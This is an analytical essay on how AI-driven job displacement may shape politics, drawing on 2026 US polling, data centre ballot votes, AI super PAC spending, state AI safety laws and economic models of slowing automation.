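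Studies disagree on how AI exposure relates to voting. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* uses surveys from 26 European countries and measures exposure by comparing AI patents with the tasks in each occupation. It finds that more exposed workers were more likely to support the radical right. Other surveys and experiments in western Europe found that exposed workers often expected AI to raise their pay and were less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right. The second result makes sense if workers see AI as a tool that helps them, but they could change their minds quickly if their pay or prospects began to fall.

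Peter Turchin, a population biologist who turned to history, argues that frustrated graduates are especially dangerous. In his theory, societies become unstable when living standards fall for ordinary people, the state runs short of money, and more people are trained for elite positions than there are positions to fill, which he calls elite overproduction. Some of the people who miss out on these positions lead movements against the system, bringing education, contacts and ambition to the grievances of poorer people. In 2010 he forecast in the journal *Nature* that instability in the United States and western Europe would peak around 2020.

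AI could increase elite overproduction even if the number of graduates doesn't rise, by reducing junior posts in law, finance and government. It could also reduce other people's pay, and Turchin considers that combination more dangerous.

Many historians doubt that such a theory can predict anything. Researchers decide what counts as an elite position or a crisis, and they can do so knowing what happened next. There are few cases to study, and each had other causes, such as war or famine. Turchin's forecast came before the American protests of 2020 and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, but a pandemic preceded both, and a disputed election preceded the attack. The number of graduates has also grown enormously in most rich democracies since the 1950s without bringing down their governments.

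So far, graduates are not the clearest losers from AI either. In Dominski and colleagues' American data, the fall in young workers in exposed occupations was clear only among those without a degree. Turchin's mechanism requires losses among graduates, which the data do not yet show.

The Great Depression is a better guide to whether losing ways to adjust can destroy a democracy, because workers lost nearly all of them at once. Research that Autor and colleagues cite found that far-right movements did better in European countries where the slump lasted longer. Germany had close to a third of its workers unemployed in 1932, and its democracy fell the next year. The United States had about a quarter unemployed in 1933, and its voters replaced the government in a normal election. Long mass unemployment seems to raise the risk of breakdown, but institutions and political leaders mattered greatly.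 Germany's republic was also only 14 years old when it fell, and it had many enemies before the slump began.

### Hit together or one group at a time

Earlier technologies tended to divide workers. Computers helped graduates and replaced clerks and factory workers, who then voted differently from graduates. AI might bring these groups together, because a lawyer and a typist who both fear for their jobs have more reason to support the same policies. On this view, AI's breadth could produce a larger and more effective political movement than any previous technology did.

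The effect may depend on timing. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, model a conflict between a movement that wants AI to assist people but not replace them and a movement that wants no such limits. Each side divides its strength equally among its parts, which fight one battle at a time. If the workers' movement has m parts, its opponents have n parts, and the opponents are s times as strong in total:

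probability that the workers win a battle = 1 ÷ (1 + s × m ÷ n)

A side loses one part's ground with each defeat and gains the same amount with each victory. The conflict ends when one side has no ground left. This table applies their formula for the final outcome to opponents with ten parts.

| Parts in the workers' movement | Chance of winning, opponents equally strong | Chance of winning, opponents five times as strong |
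|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 96% | 17% |
| 3 | 97% | 1% |
| 10 | 50% | Almost 0% |

Some division helps a movement against an equal opponent, because a completely united movement loses everything in a single defeat. But division is disastrous against a much stronger opponent, and Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is always best once the opponent is strong enough.

Uniting has a cost, such as campaign donations or time, which members pay at once. It is worth paying if:

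(chance of winning if united − chance if divided) × value of winning > cost

Suppose translators are losing work now and accountants expect to be safe for years. If their opponents are five times as strong, joining forces raises the chance of winning from 17 to 50 per cent, so the accountants should be willing to give up as much as a third of what winning is worth to them. If they wrongly think the opponents are only equally strong, they expect uniting to cut the chance from 96 to 90 per cent, and they stay out. They also stay out if they care little about the future, because they would have to make the sacrifice before they benefited.

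Park and Tegmark's main example is digital artists. In 2022 some artists campaigned against image generators, while others thought the fears were exaggerated and waited. The generators then improved so quickly that many artists lost income within a year and had less time to organise.

The model is a way of thinking through the problem, and nobody has measured its numbers. It also makes unity look easier than it is. It allows for members who would lose if their own side won, and there may be many of them. For example, an accountant who pays less for translations gains from AI that replaces translators. Mostly white areas moved right and other areas moved left in response to the same import shock, which also suggests that unity is difficult.

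Labour market evidence fits AI affecting groups of workers one after another better than all at once. Young workers and customer service representatives have been hurt first, while experienced staff in the same exposed occupations have mostly kept their jobs. If this continues, each group may be too small to win much by itself, and AI may reach the next group before the first has persuaded it to help. A sudden loss of jobs across several large office occupations would give more people a reason to act together, but it would leave them less time to do so.

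### Does democracy depend on people's work?

AI could also weaken democracy without provoking unrest. Employers and governments need people to produce goods, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, so people can win concessions by refusing. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this need helps keep states responsive to citizens, and that it would fade if AI supplied the work and the revenue. Park and Tegmark likewise expect that people who became economically useless would lose their political bargaining power.

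History supports part of this argument. Belgian workers won the vote for all men through a general strike in 1893. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, after relying on millions of them as soldiers and factory workers during the First World War. In both cases the state or employers needed people who had little formal power.

The Swing riots fit less well. Farmers with threshing machines needed few labourers in winter, so a strike would have achieved little. Yet research that Caprettini and Voth cite treats the riots as one of the pressures that led Parliament to pass the Great Reform Act of 1832. The labourers' influence came from the damage they could do. The act did little for them directly, since it extended the vote to more property owners but not to farm labourers.

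Oil-rich countries offer another test, because their governments need less tax from citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, which followed countries over long periods, found that rising oil income did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The state's need for its citizens may therefore matter more when people are trying to win democratic rights than when they already have them.

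Once people have the vote, they can use it whether or not anyone needs their labour. Retired people, for example, have great influence in most rich democracies. Frey and colleagues quote the economist Wassily Leontief's remark that farms might have changed differently if horses had been able to vote. But pensioners are a limited test of this, because they live among workers whom the economy still needs, and their pensions come largely from those workers' taxes or from assets the pensioners already own.

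The vote also depends on officials, police and soldiers who will carry out an election's result and refuse illegal orders. If machines did much of their work too, a government that ignored an election would need fewer people to cooperate. No country has tested this, and doing so would require AI far more capable and widely used than today's.

Workers have already lost bargaining power in places where robots spread. Research by Anelli and others on 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018 found that union membership fell more in regions with greater exposure to robots. Jobs moved from industries with strong unions to industries with weak ones, so workers who successfully changed sector often lost union representation. Robots did not clearly weaken unions within an industry.

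## Does fear for jobs build or weaken support for safety measures?

Workers whose unions have weakened can still use their votes and campaign donations to press for rules on AI. But the rules they want may not be safety measures, which aim to prevent severe harm, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or the loss of human control over an AI system. There are four hypotheses about how fear for jobs and support for safety measures interact, and several could be true at once.

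1. Job fear widens the coalition. A truck driver who dreads self-driving trucks and a researcher who dreads uncontrollable AI might both back a law that makes developers test their models.
2. Job fear diverts attention and money. Legislators might spend the little time they have for AI on layoffs and retraining.
3. Job fear produces demands that do little for safety, such as bans on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI.
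4. Governments come to depend on the growth that AI brings, and resist restraint whatever workers fear.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans expect AI to reduce employment. According to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share who thought AI was likely to mean fewer job opportunities rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. Gallup (2026), which asks about the next decade, found a smaller rise, from 73 to 79 per cent, so Quinnipiac's 14-point rise may overstate how far opinion moved. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center found that 64 per cent expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years.

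Majorities also want more regulation and a slower pace. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked how much the government had done to regulate AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll on the pace of development by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a second Quinnipiac poll, on independent safety standards. The table also includes a question about jobs from CBS News (2026).

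| Pollster | Dates in 2026 and sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | 13–15 May, 2,064 adults | AI's effect on the number of jobs available in the US | 65% decrease, 18% increase, 17% no effect |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March, 1,397 adults | AI's likely effect on job opportunities | 70% decrease, 7% increase, 18% little difference |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March, 1,330 adult citizens | What government has done to regulate AI | 65% too little |
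| AP-NORC, reported by Labow | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac, reported by EconoTimes | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% support |

Such questions are easy to agree with. The one on safety standards mentions slower development, but not higher prices, lower growth or a lead for China. People also worry more about the labour market than about their own jobs. In March, 30 per cent of employed adults told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21 per cent a year earlier.

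AI ranks low among voters' priorities, though how low depends on the question. In an October AP-NORC poll that let people name many issues, 35 per cent counted AI among the most important for their vote, compared with 85 per cent for the economy and 69 per cent for health care. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to pick five issues for the president and Congress, and 21 per cent included AI, about as many as chose crime or taxes. When Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, asked voters after the November midterm elections what had driven their vote, 1 per cent chose AI, the lowest figure for any option (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

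### Support for rules came before the rise in job fears

In a March survey of 2,500 adults, CBS News (2026) found that people who expected AI to reduce jobs were more likely than others to want the government to restrict it. This fits the idea that fear for jobs builds support for AI rules, but people who dislike AI for other reasons would probably also expect job losses and want restrictions.

Polling trends suggest that job fear is not the main reason people want rules. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a consumer advocacy group's collection of poll results, includes a YouGov poll from August 2023 in which 72 per cent of voters preferred to slow AI development. In an Ipsos poll from March 2026, 66 per cent agreed that it needed to slow down. The questions differed, but these results don't suggest that support for slowing AI grew as job fears did. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share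 expecting fewer jobs rose by 14 points in a year, while the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose by 5, from 69 to 74 per cent.

Regulation is also popular with people who like AI. Navigator, which works for progressive groups, found in October that 66 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation, as did 62 per cent of frequent AI users and 57 per cent of people who said they loved AI.

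Fear for jobs might still make people who already favour rules care more about those rules. The share of Navigator respondents who ranked AI as a top-five priority rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 21 per cent in October 2026, with most of the rise after August. But employers' announcements of AI layoffs had peaked in May and almost stopped by October. Public argument about losing control of AI did grow in those months. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, describe that risk as a more pressing concern than before and note that leaders of AI companies had themselves called for a slowdown. The election campaign over data centres probably contributed too.

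When Navigator asked people to choose their two greatest concerns about AI, 44 per cent chose safety and security and 35 per cent chose the economy. The safety option covered everything from scams to AI threatening humanity, so people who chose it don't necessarily fear a catastrophe. Still, the result suggests that safety advocates can find an audience without making their case about jobs.

Some polls can't separate concern about jobs from concern about safety. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81 per cent of voters want the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for "AI regulation and job protection". A voter who cares only about jobs and one who cares only about weapons would both say yes.

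In 2019 the political scientist Baobao Zhang found in an experiment that telling Americans about the threat of automation made them expect more job losses but did not change the policies they favoured. Zhang and Anil Menon later gave people different forecasts of when very capable AI would arrive. The forecasts made people somewhat more anxious about jobs but hardly altered their support for retraining or a basic income. Neither experiment measured support for safety testing, so this evidence is indirect. But if warnings about jobs barely raise support for policies that would help the jobless, they seem unlikely to raise support for audits of AI models by much.

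### Does one worry crowd out another?

Psychologists have suggested that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that worrying more about one thing makes them worry less about another. Critics of AI safety campaigns make a related claim, that talk of human extinction distracts people from present harms such as biased software. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the critics' claim in 2025. In three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants in every condition worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

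This is evidence against crowding out, but Hoes and Gilardi tested the opposite effect from the one at issue here. Their study doesn't show whether a year of news about layoffs would reduce concern about engineered viruses. Reading a few headlines is also a much milder experience than losing a job.

Research on climate change gives mixed evidence on whether economic trouble distracts people from distant risks. The economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found that when unemployment rose in an American state, its residents searched online less for global warming and more for unemployment. Yet British researchers found that concern about climate change held up during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Fear of job loss may therefore push distant risks aside most when people are actually losing jobs, and as of 2026 few Americans had lost theirs because of AI.

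In 2025, the California legislature's work on jobs did not prevent it from passing a safety bill, even though legislative time is limited. It passed SB 53, which addresses severe risks from the most advanced AI models, and SB 7, which would have required employers to involve a person when software disciplined or dismissed staff. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 and vetoed SB 7. The safety bill faced less resistance, perhaps because it affected only a handful of companies.

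The public wants both safety measures and protection for workers. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should treat keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Distrust is the harder problem. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39 per cent said neither could do a good job, and two-thirds of Americans told CBS News in May that they did not expect government policy to ensure appropriate use of AI.

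### What voters did about data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres. They approved 27 that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told the panel described by Mills that Democratic and Republican areas voted much alike.

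These votes can look like a protest against AI taking jobs. Amodei partly reads them this way in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calling hostility to data centres largely "a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI". Buchanan heard something similar in focus groups, where participants called the buildings "soulless" places in which "nobody actually works".

But voters also had ordinary reasons. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, attributes the results in ten states to concerns about electricity costs, land use and local control. In March, 65 per cent of adults told Quinnipiac they would oppose an AI data centre in their community. Of those, 72 per cent gave electricity costs as a reason, 64 per cent water use and 41 per cent noise. Quinnipiac offered only those three reasons, so its poll can't show how many were worried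 about their jobs. In a poll that did include job loss, reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29 per cent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21 per cent named job loss.

Candidates followed the same priorities. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, proposed ending a data centre tax exemption that could cost the state nearly $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, had called for a pause on construction until the legislature could pass restrictions (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

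Local bans on data centres do little to reduce severe risks. If a county refuses a data centre, the company can build it in the next county, and the refusal doesn't make anyone test a model or secure it against theft. A national moratorium, which Senator Bernie Sanders called for in December 2025 partly to give democracy time to "catch up" with AI, could slow the training of new models. It might also support pay if the cost of computing limits wages, as in Restrepo's model. Local bans would have neither effect unless they became so widespread that developers had nowhere left to build.

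### Unions, safety groups and campaign money

The broadest coalition so far came together in 2025 to oppose a Republican proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Unions, child-protection groups, state attorneys general and AI safety organisations all objected, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. These groups did not have to agree on what a good AI law would contain, only that states should remain free to pass one.

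Agreement on what to do is harder. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing AI more capable than people until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Its list of dangers began with "human economic obsolescence" and ended with extinction. Its signatories ranged from AI researchers to the conservative strategist Steve Bannon. A month earlier, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill to make developers submit advanced AI for government evaluation. It counted serious damage to labour markets as a harm alongside loss of control. Both documents list the two fears together and leave open what a regulator should do when a model is safe but puts people out of work.

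Unions are divided according to the work their members do. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, backed an earlier California safety bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Construction unions have supported data centres because their members build them. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, told the panel that young union members in Michigan feared going into debt to learn a trade that AI would then eliminate. He admitted that his party did not yet have a robust answer for them.

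AI groups' campaign money went mostly into a fight over regulation. Leading the Future, a network of political groups funded partly by AI investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Public First, which has substantial funding from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), AI groups spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress.

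Much of the money was spent on a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City, where Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, was a candidate. Sledge (2026) analysed campaign finance records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) gives the totals. The two networks spent $50.7 million in all the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. Stan's figures for the same race add up to about $23 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters want such laws.

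The November results were also ambiguous. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its most in any competitive race, supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, but she lost after her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Yet most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, in an election that gave Democrats control of Congress. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say* (White, 2026) concludes that most of the money that AI and cryptocurrency groups spent on competitive races backed losers, though cryptocurrency firms supplied about two-thirds of the total. The industry's failure to get the result it wanted leaves room for safety laws, but the same elections gave legislators stronger reasons to act on electricity bills.

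### What the state laws regulate

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are the main American laws on severe AI risks, and none of them limits layoffs. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, so a million lost jobs would not qualify. Under SB 53, large developers must publish how they manage such risks and report serious incidents, and they may not punish staff who raise concerns. New York's law is similar, and Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028.

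The arguments for the laws also centred on harms other than job losses. Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, supported all three, describes them as transparency measures that would give the public evidence about biological weapons and AI that acts against its operators' intentions. Anthropic was warning about job losses at the same time, but it proposed separate policies to address them.

The dates also suggest that fear for jobs was not necessary for states to pass safety laws. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and Newsom signed SB 53 that September, both before Quinnipiac recorded the jump in job fears. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, after the jump. Some legislators may have voted for the laws because constituents were uneasy about AI in general.

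New York handles jobs through a different rule. Since 2025 the state has asked employers who give notice of mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. Their answers, if honest, provide information about displacement but not about dangerous models.

### Why economists might slow automation

The jobs and safety agendas come closest on the pace of automation. In "Inefficient Automation", Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi use a model to show why firms may automate too fast, even judged on efficiency alone. A firm weighs the cost of a machine today against savings in later years, and might treat $1.20 in five years as worth $1 now. A clerk who has lost a job and can't borrow while retraining might need $3 in five years to make up for losing $1 now. Many of automation's benefits arrive later, when the clerk needs them less, and the firm ignores this. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that a government that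 can't fully compensate displaced workers should slow automation.

Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo reach a similar conclusion in "Optimal Gradualism". When people take time to change jobs, a temporary tax on a new technology or on imports spreads the change over more years, and the government can remove the tax as workers adjust. Lehr and Restrepo apply this to Chinese imports and to the automation of routine jobs.

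These arguments depend on slow adjustment and inadequate compensation, so better unemployment benefits would weaken them. They also concern how fast firms use a technology, whereas safety advocates worry mainly about how fast developers build more powerful systems.

Anthropic (2026) builds on this research in an economic policy framework that ties its proposals to American unemployment.

| Unemployment | What Anthropic proposes |
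|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts that would eventually cover everyone; wage insurance; tax credits for firms that move staff to new roles; easier entry to licensed occupations |
| About 10% | Unemployment insurance that lasts longer automatically; payments to people who have exhausted it or can't find a first job; rules and incentives that manage the pace of displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support; possible new taxes on capital gains or AI use; more public spending on work such as teaching and care |

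Anthropic supports slowing displacement only if the rules cover every firm, because a firm that slowed alone would lose customers to the rest. Anthropic also warns in its framework that tax credits for keeping people in their jobs help with a temporary shock but could make matters worse if most income eventually has to come from something other than work.

Unemployment is a weak trigger for these steps. It was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, below the first trigger level, although hiring of young people in exposed occupations had already fallen. Anthropic also wants governments to watch labour force participation, wages and labour's share of income, but it sets no thresholds for them. A company that sells AI benefits if restrictions start late, though Anthropic has been more willing to accept them than Leading the Future's backers.

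### Rules that protect jobs but not safety, and the reverse

Amodei's safety proposals do not depend on unemployment reaching a certain level. He wants independent testers to check the most powerful models now for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block a model that failed, as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. Such a rule might also protect jobs, depending on which models fail.

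| Rule | Effect on jobs | Effect on severe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests before release | Delays displacement if a model fails | Direct, if the tests are good |
| Tests of models that a developer uses only internally | Almost none | Direct |
| Tax credits for keeping staff | Direct | None |
| Temporary tax on replacing workers with AI | Slows displacement | Slight, because developers can keep building |
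| Local ban on a data centre | Moves construction jobs elsewhere | Almost none |
| National limit on computing power for AI | Slows displacement | Slows development, but makes no existing model safer |

Job losses and safety risks can come from different AI systems. A customer service chatbot can replace thousands of workers without being able to help anyone make a weapon. A developer's newest model, which only its own researchers use, may be the most dangerous one in existence and displace hardly anyone. A coalition that unites around "slowing AI" can therefore split when it has to write a bill. A union could accept a deal that guaranteed retraining but left models untested, while a safety group could accept one that let employers replace any number of workers with models that passed its tests.

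Some measures can help with both safety and jobs. If developers had to tell the government what their newest models can do, safety officials could look for dangerous abilities and labour officials could prepare for changes in the occupations likely to be affected next. Tests that delay a release also give workers time to adjust, but usually only months, and retraining takes years.

### When a government needs the growth

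President Donald Trump has opposed slowing AI because he fears China would gain an advantage. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) describes spending on AI as an engine of American growth and reports that four technology companies planned to spend a combined $650 billion. A government that counts on such investment has a reason to avoid rules that might interrupt it, as do construction workers on data centre sites.

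The evidence that this dependence blocks safety rules is thin. Trump gives rivalry with China as his reason, and an administration could hold that view whatever AI did for growth. Voters do not share his priorities. Only about half of adults told AP-NORC that promoting innovation was highly important, slightly fewer said the same of competing with China, and 67 per cent disapproved of his handling of AI. Mamo noted that Greg Abbott in Texas and Josh Shapiro in Pennsylvania, governors from opposite parties, both grew more sceptical of data centres as election day approached. Abbott still lost. Voters can therefore weaken politicians' attachment to AI investment, at least where the costs are visible.

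Policies meant to help workers could make them more dependent on the growth of AI. Anthropic suggests funding investment accounts partly with shares in AI companies, and lists taxes on AI use as a possible way to fund income support. If millions of people without jobs lived on such payments, a safety rule that delayed a profitable model would cut the value of their accounts or the money available for their benefits. People can come to defend such payments firmly. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982, and Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising larger dividends. That does not show that Alaskans oppose safety rules for oil companies. Beneficiaries would have less to lose from restraint in AI if their fund held shares across the whole economy.

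### If displacement is mild, sudden or well compensated

If displacement stays mild, the part of the coalition motivated by job fear will probably weaken, because each year without the large losses people were told to expect will make the warnings less credible. Critics are already making that argument. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs* (2026) finds that only 13 of 28 widely cited publications on AI and employment predict or report significant displacement, and it calls the idea of AI as an unstoppable force convenient for companies that want to cut staff. A safety campaign that relied on forecasts of mass unemployment could lose credibility with them, even though a slow labour market effect is not evidence about whether a model can help make a weapon. Support for testing would probably survive, because it was high before job fears rose, but legislators would feel less pressure to act on it.

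A sudden loss of jobs would bring AI to the top of the political agenda but might draw attention away from safety. In a March survey of 6,594 people, Blue Rose Research (2026) found 79 per cent concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI-driven job losses. If several large office occupations shrank within a year, legislators would face immediate demands for benefits and limits on layoffs, and the climate research suggests that people who are losing work pay less attention to other risks. Governments short of tax revenue might also become keener to attract AI investment. On the other hand, emergencies make unusual laws possible, and a law to manage the pace of AI could include safety tests. Those tests would need to be drafted in advance, much as Anthropic wants the extension of unemployment insurance to be automatic.

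Higher pay or generous public payments could make AI more popular and make it harder to win support for restraint. Navigator found that people anxious about their finances or the economy were more anxious than hopeful about AI, by 49 to 23 per cent, while people confident about them were more hopeful than anxious, by 44 to 29. But most people who already love the technology want more regulation of it, so prosperity need not end support for safety rules. It would remove much of the anger that makes politicians hurry, and safety advocates would have to rely on arguments about the dangers of AI itself.
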